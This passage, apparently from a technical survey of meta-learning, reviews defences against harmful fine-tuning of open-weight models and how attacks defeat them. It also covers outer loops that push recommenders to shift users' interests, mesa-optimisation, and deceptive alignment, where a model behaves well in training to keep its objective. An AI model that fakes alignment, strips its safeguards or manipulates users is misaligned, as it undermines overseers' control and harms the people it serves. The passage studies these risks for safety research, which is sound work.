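*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second network that takes the model's internal activity as input and generates harmful changes to its weights. The two networks train in alternation, so the second keeps adapting to the model's defences. Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that was one-fifth harmful. After this fine-tuning, the largest model's rate of unsafe answers was 44.2% with ordinary safety training, 33.0% with TAR and 9.8% with AntiDote, with no loss of accuracy on the harmless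 part of the data. Booster, an earlier method that simulates a single fine-tuning step, reached 13.5% on that model and did slightly better than AntiDote on one of the others.

Longer simulations are the aim of *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), whose method is called PATCHER. It simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, δ. Then it trains the model to give safe answers both at θ and at θ + δ:

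$$\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

The program reuses each δ for 1,000 training steps, so the whole procedure takes only 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. The table shows how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters complied with harmful requests after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on mixed data. PATCHER had simulated attacks using only examples from the first collection.

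| Source of the harmful data | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the first collection | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Second collection | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Third collection | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

TAR did worse here than no special defence, although Sanyal and colleagues had found it better than ordinary training. Booster had nearly matched AntiDote in their tests, but here it was no better than ordinary training against attacks using the first collection. The two papers used different models and fine-tuning set-ups, and each paper's new method did best overall. Their rankings are weak evidence of how a method would fare against someone else's attack.

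### Attacks outside the simulation

PATCHER's protection shrinks as the harmful data becomes less like the data in its simulations, and on the third collection most of it is gone. TAR showed the same dependence during development. One kind of fine-tuning defeated an early version, leaving WMDP accuracy at 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added that kind to the simulations, the figure fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but it is also evidence that the protection didn't extend to that attack until the simulations included it.

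Protection generalises better to longer fine-tuning attacks than to different kinds of attack. TAR simulated attacks of 64 steps during training, and the resulting protection held against attacks of 500 steps. Longer simulations gave longer protection. Tamirisa and colleagues later found a bug that had made their test runs reuse data orders from the simulated ones. With the bug fixed, the protection still held for 500 steps, but at 1,000 it varied from run to run.

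*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a definition that makes the limitation explicit. It measures resistance as the number of steps an attacker needs:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})=\min\{t:\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}$$

where ε is the loss at which the attack counts as a success. 𝒜 is the attack protocol, which specifies the optimiser, the step sizes and which weights may change. A model therefore has one such number for every protocol, and a high value for one does not imply a high value for another.

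The usual assumption that future tasks come from the training distribution fails here, because an attacker chooses the task after receiving the weights. Sanyal and colleagues write the defender's real problem as

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\mathcal{A}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}\big(\mathcal{A}(\theta)\big)$$

where L_unsafe is high if the model prefers harmful answers after the attack. Nobody can compute the maximum over all possible attacks, so each method substitutes a sample of attacks or a trained attacker. The resulting guarantee covers the later training that the developer simulated and, with luck, training that resembles it. Independent evaluations have since overcome both TAR and SEAM, according to *Fool's Gold* (2026), and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that all 21 open models they tested, TAR's included, lost their safeguards to at least one kind of tampering.

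Few developers report running such tests before releasing a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

### What a higher cost is worth

Defenders of these methods reply that they never promised a guarantee. Henderson and colleagues wanted misuse to take more data, computing and skill, ideally so much that an attacker would rather train a model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance and recommend it only as a supplement to other measures. A defence that stops only people with little skill or patience may still prevent a good deal of harm.

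How much harmful fine-tuning this resistance prevents depends on how much harder it makes the process. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the goal as making safeguards about as difficult to remove as fully retraining the model. Resistance to a few hundred steps of fine-tuning falls far short of that. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Under the strongest attacks, models protected by TAR and another earlier defence ended up about as harmful as those protected by the paper's method, which the paper suggests is a sign of a limit common to current methods.

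Making harmful fine-tuning harder also helps less if only one person has to do it. Someone who removes the safeguards can publish the altered weights, and the developer can neither recall the original model nor repair the copies already in circulation. The added difficulty is therefore most useful against misuse that requires each attacker to fine-tune the model separately because a single altered copy would not serve them all.

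## Side effects of an outer loop: unintended incentives and unfamiliar learning dynamics

Attackers defeat tamper-resistance training by doing something its outer loop never simulated. An outer loop can also cause problems on the task it was built for, even without an attacker. Adding one changes which high-scoring strategies training can find, and designers may have been relying on training not to find some of them.

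Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a case of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing who uses the service and what they like so that clicks become easier to predict. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. But most supervised learning assumes that it doesn't happen, as does the formula in the first section, where the task distribution p(T) doesn't depend on ω.

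An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. Krueger and colleagues call it hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A recommender that learns only from the current click can't link today's choice of article to a more predictable audience tomorrow, so the incentive to change the audience is present but hidden.

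### A dilemma between present and future selves

Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −½ per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The inner loop optimises only the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect, which is what the designers want here. An agent that cooperates is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future inputs.

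Agents without an outer loop almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and slightly changes every agent's settings. The reward was unchanged, and the method ranked agents only by their reward on the latest step, yet with large populations and short intervals the agents often learned to cooperate.

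The effect arises partly because the outer loop compares agents over a longer period than the inner loop does. But it also appeared with T = 1, where the periods are equal. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's successive actions, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is receiving the benefit. In their example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, and the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. The new defector earns ½ next, while the first drops to −½. If we continue the arithmetic, both then earn −½, less than the cooperators, and the outer loop begins to replace them.

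Two further experiments distinguish between these explanations. With an outer loop that used a standard reinforcement-learning method instead of copying, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can pick up the correlation without an outer loop. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point chosen to make this possible. So methods without an outer loop can also reveal a hidden incentive, and optimising an agent only for immediate reward doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

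The supervised version of the test has the same structure. A model predicts two random quantities that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. However, a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other exactly zero on the next step. This bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other quantity's variance from the next step's error. Models with population-based training often made the bad guess, and models without it hardly ever did.

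### Swapping learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. An agent that cooperates then improves the next round for the agent that replaces it. This raises a competitor's score, so the outer loop no longer rewards cooperation. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except with ten agents and T = 1, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

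It did not work in the more realistic experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, the type of user who sees it becomes more interested in its topic. User types that like what they are shown also come back more often. Any recommender therefore somewhat changes both users' interests and the mix of users who visit, and Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop would increase these changes. They trained 20 small networks to predict clicks and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate.

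With the outer loop, accuracy rose sooner, the user base changed faster, and users' interests ended up further from where they began. More accurate recommenders might change their users more anyway, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused more change than those without it, but at low accuracy they caused less. This is fair evidence that the selection step rewarded changing the users in itself, but the simulation is crude. The result depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each user type and on the user base changing faster than users' interests.

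Context swapping had no clear effect on the shift here, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. The copies of the news service become less alike as their users change, and real audiences would differ even more. A recommender that suits one copy may therefore not suit the next.

Population-based training copies weights directly, which gives it more power over behaviour than an outer loop that only adjusts a learning rate, so the results may not apply to MAML or a learned optimiser. They are more relevant to a company that tries several versions of a recommender on live users and keeps the most successful, which is much the same selection step.

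### Learning everything at once

An outer loop can also change the order in which a model learns the parts of a problem. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared ordinary networks trained by gradient descent on one problem with LSTMs that an outer loop had trained on many such problems. The LSTMs then learned new problems in context.

In linear regression, the target function is a sum of separate input–output patterns, each with its own strength s. Earlier work had shown that networks with several layers learn the strong patterns first. The reason is visible in a network with one weight per layer, a and b, whose estimate of the strength is u = ab. If both weights start out small and equal, gradient descent in very small steps on the loss ½(s − ab)² gives

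$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

While u is small it grows at a rate of about 2s, so a strong pattern takes off long before a weak one. A Bayesian learner behaves differently. If its prior for a weight w is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance σ², and it has n examples with inputs of typical size 1, then its estimate is on average about

$$\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,w$$

The fraction it has learned doesn't depend on w, so it learns strong and weak patterns together. Rabinowitz found that the LSTMs also learned them together, using about a thousandth of the data.

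In the second experiment, the target was a sum of five sine waves, which ordinary networks learn from the slowest to the fastest. The third used reinforcement learning. There were five situations and five actions, and each situation had a different correct action, which paid off 80% of the time while the others paid off 20% of the time. An ordinary network that has learned the right action for one situation tends to choose it in the others as well, and so rarely tries the actions it needs there. The table shows how many times longer the slower part of each problem took to learn:

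| Problem | Parts compared | Gradient descent | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | a pattern and one 50 times as strong | 9 | 1.05 |
| Sine waves | fastest and slowest wave | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | last and first situation learned | about 400 | 4.3 |

The architecture doesn't explain the difference in the regression experiments, because an LSTM trained on a single problem learned in the same order as the other ordinary networks.

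Engineers often stop training an ordinary network early, expecting it to have learned the main structure but not the details. A meta-trained model that has seen too few examples is more likely to have everything partly right. Its worst errors occur on problems unlike those in its meta-training. An LSTM that Rabinowitz meta-trained only on the third, fourth and fifth frequencies didn't fit waves outside that range at all, including the slow ones that an ordinary network learns first. A prior that rules out those waves would have the same effect.

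When a pattern was stronger than nearly all those in training, the LSTMs also failed to learn its full strength. The Bayesian formula does not predict this, since its fraction is the same for any w. Rabinowitz suggests that very large outputs push the LSTM's units to their limits.

The experiments used small problems and only one kind of meta-learner. A model's typical errors may also depend on when its outer loop stopped. Early in meta-training, the LSTMs trained on sine waves could learn only the slow ones, while those trained on linear problems were better at learning the weak patterns than the strong ones.

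### When the trained model does the searching

Krueger and Rabinowitz both studied outer loops that someone had deliberately added. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that ordinary training may create a second level of optimisation by itself. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through options, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search through options. They call a trained network that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta").

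A simple model gives one reason why training might produce such a network. Suppose the network will meet N situations that each need a different policy, and that training has a total budget P. If training prepares policies in advance, it has to divide its effort among all N. A search that the network carries out on the spot goes entirely into the situation at hand. If a network that can do x units of search costs f(x) to train, each situation receives

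$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

More search is worthwhile as long as training the system to do one more unit of it takes less than N units of optimization. Training should favour search more as situations become more varied, and meta-learning deliberately supplies varied tasks. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model rests on many questionable assumptions. They also expect a penalty on computing time to have the opposite effect, favouring ready-made rules over search.

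They worry most about which objective the agent learns. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, much as two rules fit the strings "a, aa, aaa". If the agent has learned the second objective and then meets blue doors, it may navigate just as skilfully to red things instead of doors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this problem is not specific to reinforcement learning. It also describes a more troubling case, deceptive alignment, in which a model that understands it is being trained behaves well so that training does not change its objective.

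The argument combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- a trained network can contain a learning algorithm
- a trained network can choose actions by optimising an internal objective
- that objective can differ from the one used in training

### A learning algorithm inside a network

Rabinowitz's LSTMs already support the claim about learning algorithms, since they learn new problems with fixed weights. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, went further and identified the algorithm. They trained Transformers only to predict the next state s of simulated physical systems. A learner could do this by fitting a matrix Φ that turns each state into the next. Starting from Φ = 0, one step of gradient descent of size η on the squared errors so far gives the prediction

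$$\Phi s_t=\eta\sum_{t'<t}s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'}\cdot s_t)$$

This calculation weights what followed each earlier state by how similar that state was to the current one. A single layer of simplified attention, the operation that relates parts of a Transformer's input, can compute it exactly. Each state must first be paired with the one before it, which the early layers of the trained networks had learned to do. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the later layers carry out gradient-based learning on the context.

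They call this mesa-optimisation. But the network's internal objective is to reduce prediction error on the context, which is close to what the training rewarded, and the network takes no actions. The result is therefore poor evidence that training produces the kind of agents that concern Hubinger and colleagues.

### A planner in a box-pushing game

Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad move can ruin a level. The network researchers have studied most is small, with 1.28 million parameters according to *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024). Its designers trained it with reinforcement learning and gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure.

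Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activity of an agent's network, which way the agent would later push a box off each square. The predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The routes also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

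To test whether these plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to represent the long one. When they did this for the agent's own route, the agent took the long way in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer they altered. When they did it for a box's route, the change worked in 56% to 81% of trials. Similar changes in random directions worked in at most 34%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that such a network's plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time to compute.

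Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning algorithm from the weights. Some parts of the network's memory act as maps of the board, each marking the squares from which a box should move in one particular direction. At every step, the weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the 59 maps that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening the weights that extend the paths allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 board.

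Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. The evidence that this network plans is strong, but it is less clear whether the network has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the same activity stores both the paths and the values that rank them. *Pacing Outside the Box* cautions that the network may not behave as a utility maximiser, an agent whose choices all serve one consistent measure of value. Hubinger and colleagues say that "optimiser" has no definition that is both general and precise. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another architecture and another game, but leave open whether agents generally learn to plan.

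### Evidence that the objectives differ

The Sokoban network's internal values differ from its reward. The game deducts 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path values don't reflect length at all. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. They used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a network can score well in training without representing the reward correctly.

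A more harmful difference appeared in 2022 experiments by Langosco and colleagues, recounted in *The Veto Variable* (2026). Agents kept their skills in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal, even though the training reward had been correct. This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that it can happen when training comes close to maximising average reward, because environments where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour may be too rare to affect the average much. The paper also proves that goal misgeneralisation can't happen when training minimises worst-case expected regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find a policy that minimised worst-case regret.

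However, an agent can pursue the wrong goal without optimising an internal objective. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree, a readable set of if-then tests. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree solved that environment but got stuck when either the goal or the lava was moved. It did no search, so the failure came from its learned rules. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict agents' goals from their training history, using a few variables from theories of animal conditioning. It does not assume that the agent searches.

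*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) questions whether capable models pursue wrong goals consistently. It divides a model's error into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. Steady pursuit of a wrong objective would show up as bias, but in a synthetic environment variance came to dominate as models grew, so their failures looked more like accidents. This counts against the assumption in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, which they say needs more work. But a small consistent bias could still do more harm than large random errors.

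Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether today's AI agents, which appear to reason, optimise a goal internally. Their analysis depended on memory laid out square by square like the game board, and a language model's activity is not laid out that way.

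## What counts as a task and what counts as meta-learning

Von Oswald and colleagues trained Transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, but the models developed an internal learning algorithm. Some researchers would call that training meta-learning and others would not. The definition matters because each one implies a different test of whether a system has learned to learn.

### Definitions by result and by procedure

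In the mid-1990s, Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* considered a learner that faces a series of tasks and can use the first n − 1 when it meets the n-th. According to Hospedales and colleagues, Thrun later defined learning to learn as occurring when performance on tasks from a given family improves with the number of tasks seen.

In Thrun's experiment, the new task was to tell photographs of a shoe from photographs of sunglasses after training on one picture of each. The earlier data were 100 pictures each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a cola can and a book. An ordinary network trained without the earlier data got 59.7% right, where guessing would give 50%. Thrun then trained a network on the earlier objects to judge whether two pictures show the same thing, and used it to compare new pictures with the shoe. Accuracy rose to 75.2%. With 20 training pictures,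 the ordinary network reached 88.4% and the learned comparison 87.3%, so the learned comparison no longer had an advantage.

Another of his methods trained one network on all the objects at once, with a separate output for each. This is multi-task learning, and Thrun's definition includes it whenever it helps (here it hardly did, at 62.1%). Hospedales and colleagues object that few people now use "meta-learning" to mean multi-task learning, or transfer learning, in which a network trains on one task and then continues on another. They require an explicit objective that scores the outcome of the inner loop, and a program that optimises the inner loop end to end against that objective. Pre-training followed by fine-tuning does not qualify, because nothing in the pre-training scores the outcome of the fine-tuning.

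By the same requirement, only some hyperparameter tuning counts as meta-learning. Hospedales and colleagues include a learning rate found by following a metagradient but exclude one found by random search, even if both searches used the same score. This distinction is hard to defend, since the evolution strategies that trained VeLO also try random changes and compare the results.

El Bouchattaoui (2020), in *Meta-Learning and Representation Learner*, excludes transfer learning for the same reason but counts hyperparameter optimisation as meta-learning, with no exception for random search. The formal definition, which follows Baxter, assumes a probability distribution over tasks. The meta-learner takes samples from n tasks and returns a learning algorithm. Tuning a setting on one dataset involves only one task (n = 1), so it fits the informal description much better than the formal definition.

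Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, return to results and put them in a formula. For each task t they compare the same learner's expected error with and without the data from other tasks:

$$\mathrm{LE}_t=\frac{\text{error on } t \text{ with only the data from } t}{\text{error on } t \text{ with all the data}}$$

The learner has meta-learned if the weighted average of these ratios is above 1:

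$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{LE}_t>1$$

The weights add up to 1 and express how much someone cares about each task. They need not match how often each task turns up, so the definition works without a task distribution. Weak meta-learning means the plain average of the ratios is above 1, and strong meta-learning means every ratio is above 1.

An average of ratios can indicate meta-learning even when the average error rises. Suppose two tasks count equally and the error on each is 20% with only its own data. Adding the other task's data lowers one error to 5% and raises the other to 60%. The ratios of old error to new are 4 and 1/3, which average about 2.2, so the learner has weakly meta-learned even though its average error rose from 20% to 32.5%. This would be a failure under the working formula in the first section, which averages losses instead. It isn't strong meta-learning either, because one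 task got worse.

Geisa and colleagues also require the learner to have the same settings in both parts of the ratio, which excludes tuning a learning rate between them. This requirement would also exclude MAML if the starting weights counted as a setting, so one has to treat the outer and inner loops as a single learner. They expect some readers to disagree with their choice of names, but they care more about having one measure for every kind of learning.

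Other definitions are wider or narrower than these four. *Meta-Learning* (Vanschoren, 2018) covers any learning based on prior experience with other tasks. This includes transfer learning but excludes multi-task learning, because the tasks arrive together and none of the experience is prior. Schmidhuber reserves "true metalearning" for systems whose learning algorithm is a program that can rewrite its own code in any computable way. This excludes transfer learning and the tuning of settings. On a strict reading, it also excludes MAML, because its inner loop is always gradient descent.

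### The cases under each definition

The columns below apply the definitions of Thrun, Hospedales and colleagues, El Bouchattaoui, and Geisa and colleagues, from left to right.

| Case | More tasks, better results | Explicit outer objective | Outer objective, any tuning | Weighted gain over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML on tasks like its training tasks | yes | yes | yes | yes, on average |
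| Meta-SGD on modular arithmetic, tested beyond its training range | no | yes | yes | no |
| One artificial language with shuffled symbols | yes, if each shuffle is a task | yes | yes, if each shuffle is a task | yes, on average |
| DiscoRL on new games | probably | yes | yes | yes, on average |
| Choosing training data for one model | no | yes | yes | only as transfer |
| Random search for a learning rate | no | no | yes | no |
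| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | yes, if it helps | no | no | yes, if it helps |
| Ordinary language-model pre-training | yes, if each document is a task | unclear | unclear | yes, if it helps |

Most of the disagreements arise because Thrun and Geisa et al. define meta-learning by its result, while Hospedales et al. and El Bouchattaoui define it by the procedure used. The clearest example is Bencomo et al.'s modular arithmetic experiment. An outer loop trained the starting weights and step sizes, so the experiment counts as meta-learning under the procedural definitions. But on sawtooth functions with longer teeth, the result was worse than a random start, so in that case it doesn't count under the definitions based on results.

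Conversely, a network can meet Thrun's definition without an outer objective. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports that a standard image network, trained on one task after another, learned each new task faster the more tasks it had already learned.

Definitions of meta-learning also disagree about data selection, but for another reason. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted how many times each training example was used to improve one model on one target, so their work doesn't meet a definition that requires improvement over a series of tasks. Hospedales and colleagues allow for a single task, since the outer loop can run many training episodes on it.

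DiscoRL passes Geisa and colleagues' test rather too easily. Their ratio compares a learner with the same learner without its earlier tasks. Without its earlier games, DiscoRL is a random meta-network that produces meaningless targets, so outperforming that network shows little. Oh and colleagues compared their rule with the best hand-designed ones, a harder test that none of the four definitions requires.

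If meta-learning is defined by procedure, the label shows only that a developer tried to shape how a model learns. Someone who wants to control what the model concludes also has to measure whether the attempt worked, and the result holds only for the tasks tested.

### How the data are cut into tasks

All four definitions take the tasks as given, but someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. In the first section's insect example, the species' mean lengths were spread around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals varied around their species' mean by 2 cm. Suppose a museum uses thousands of such specimens to train a network to predict the next length from three others.

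If each task holds specimens of one species, the best forecast after specimens of 16, 12 and 15 cm is 13.8 cm, and the average squared error over all species is about 5.2. If the program instead fills each task at random from the whole collection, the first three specimens carry no information about the fourth, so the best forecast is always 10 cm, with an average squared error of 13. A network trained on these random tasks learns to ignore the first three specimens, even though the collection and the loss function are the same in both cases.

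It would also learn to ignore its data if every task came from the same species. If that species had a mean of 14 cm, the outer loop could store 14 in the weights, and the inner loop would have nothing left to learn. The meta-parameters can hold anything that stays the same across tasks. The inner loop only has to learn what differs between tasks and can be inferred from a task's data.

This explains why Goodale and colleagues could meta-train on a single language by shuffling its symbols between episodes. With ten symbols, AnBn alone has 90 versions, since A can be any of the ten and B any of the other nine. The starting weights can't store the right symbols, because these keep changing, but they can store the counting that every version needs. Without the shuffling, the outer loop could have memorised the language. Few-shot image benchmarks similarly reassign the labels in every task.

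Tasks are harder to count in DiscoRL. Oh and colleagues list 57 or 103 environments, but the outer loop scores the learning rule over short windows, in agents at many stages of learning. A novice and an expert playing the same game need different targets, so they are different problems for the rule. Each of VeLO's tasks was a whole run from random weights, and its trouble with partly trained models shows what happens when a designer defines tasks too narrowly.

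### Whether ordinary pre-training is meta-learning

Nobody divides the training text of a language model into tasks for it, yet the model learns to learn in context. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's pre-training as an outer loop for that reason. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, go much further. They count any distribution of sequences as a meta-learning setting if the best predictions with the whole context have a lower expected loss than the best predictions without it:

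$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1,\ldots,o_t))\big]<\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t,t))\big]$$

Here π* is the best possible policy for the inputs in its brackets, and o is an observation. The policy on the right receives only the current observation and the time t. The time is included because without it, a fixed sequence would seem to require memory.

By this standard, very simple problems qualify. A network that repeats a list of numbers after a delay has to use its context, and after training it can repeat lists that were not in its data. Grammar also qualifies. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", a network has to link "feed" to "boys" and not to the nearer "Fred", and very simple networks could already do this in 1991. Lampinen and colleagues place learning from worked examples further along the same scale, together with following instructions, playing a role and continuing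 a time series. They suggest that these more complex abilities may come from the simple ones.

The derivation for log loss in the section on invented languages supports part of this view, because it holds whether or not anyone has labelled the sources of the sequences. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network never received labels for its random programs either. So the lack of labels doesn't distinguish language-model pre-training from deliberate meta-learning, and both have the same outer objective. They differ in who decided what varies from one sequence to the next. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich wrote a generator that makes a new language every time, whereas English grammar is the same in millions of documents and a model can store it in its weights.

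The boundary between the two loops depends partly on engineering choices. Developers often pack several unrelated documents into one training sequence, so the context runs across them. Some systems also take gradient steps on the examples in a prompt before answering, which puts the inner loop back into the weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, found a further level of learning inside the prompt. They gave a language model several learning problems in a row, and it learned the later ones better than the earlier ones. Its expectations also moved towards the true statistics of those problems, so the prompt was setting a prior, which the outer loop usually does.

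Lampinen and colleagues concede that such a broad definition may seem to make the term meaningless. They add that training on such sequences doesn't guarantee any particular kind of generalisation. A model based only on counts of which words follow others uses some context, but nobody would expect it to learn a new task from examples. If memorising is enough to lower the loss, a network may do that instead.

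*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, April 2026) shows that ordinary training can induce little generalisation when memorising is enough. Cacioli trained small Transformers on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the three adjectives stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. All blickets had the same shape but varied in colour and texture, and the other 31 nouns followed the same pattern. Young children who learn enough nouns that each name things of one shape come to expect new nouns to do the same. Psychologists call this kind of generalisation, about what categories have in common, an overhypothesis.

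After training, the networks chose the right shape word for the old nouns every time. For new nouns they scored between 50% and 52%, where chance is 50%. Cacioli concludes that learning to predict the next word did not produce the overhypothesis.

The main test can't support that conclusion. The networks had to choose between two shape words for a noun they had never seen, with no example of the noun in the prompt. A learner that had learned that nouns go with shapes would still have to guess which shape. Networks trained on scrambled sentences that lacked this regularity scored about the same.

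A follow-up test is more informative. Cacioli put one example in the prompt, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and checked how highly the networks ranked "sallo" when "zull" came up again. Its average rank improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the next sentence was about a different new noun. The networks had become more likely to repeat a recent shape word but had not connected it with zulls. They could hardly have done so, because training had never adjusted their internal codes for the new nouns, and every new noun produced almost identical activity.

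The networks didn't need to learn a noun's shape from context. "Blicket" appeared with "mundi" in every sentence, so the weights could store the pair, much as they could store a language whose symbols never change. If the shapes had been reassigned in each document and the nouns had appeared several times, a network would have had to use the earlier sentences to work out a blicket's shape in that document. Cacioli contrasts the result with earlier work by Lake and Baroni, who trained networks on many artificial grammars and found that they generalised much as people do. Cacioli also accepts that more varied sentences might have changed the result.

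Pre-training is therefore meta-learning to a degree that depends on the text. It trains a model to learn from context when the context contains useful information for prediction that the weights don't. Real text is full of such information, including new names, invented characters and the rules of an unfamiliar game. But nobody chose it to instill a particular bias, so pre-training is a poor way to control what a model will conclude from its prompt.

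### When plain training does as well

If pre-training can produce a good learner without an outer loop of its own, adding one should improve results enough to justify the extra computation. Tian and colleagues questioned whether it does in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020). They pooled all the training classes of a few-shot benchmark into one large classification problem and trained a network on it in the ordinary way. They then froze the network and fitted a simple linear classifier to the few labelled pictures of each new task. On MiniImageNet, with one picture per class, the classifier was right about 62% of the time, which matched the best meta-learning methods that used a similar network.

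That seems to contradict Raghu and colleagues, whose jointly trained network scored only 26.5% on the same benchmark. But the two experiments labeled the data differently. Raghu and colleagues kept the tasks and their arbitrary labels, so the network had to give the same output for frogs in one task and boats in another. Tian and colleagues gave each class its own output, which removed this conflict. Their network was also larger, so the gap can't be due to the labels alone.

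Miranda and colleagues looked for an explanation in the benchmarks. In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022), they measured the average distance between a benchmark's tasks and found that MiniImageNet's tasks are much alike. MAML and plain pre-training reached similar accuracy when they used the same network and optimiser and were both trained until they stopped improving. A sequel, *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023), extended the comparison to 21 benchmarks. On average, pre-training did better where the tasks were alike and MAML did better where they were diverse, but the average differences were small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

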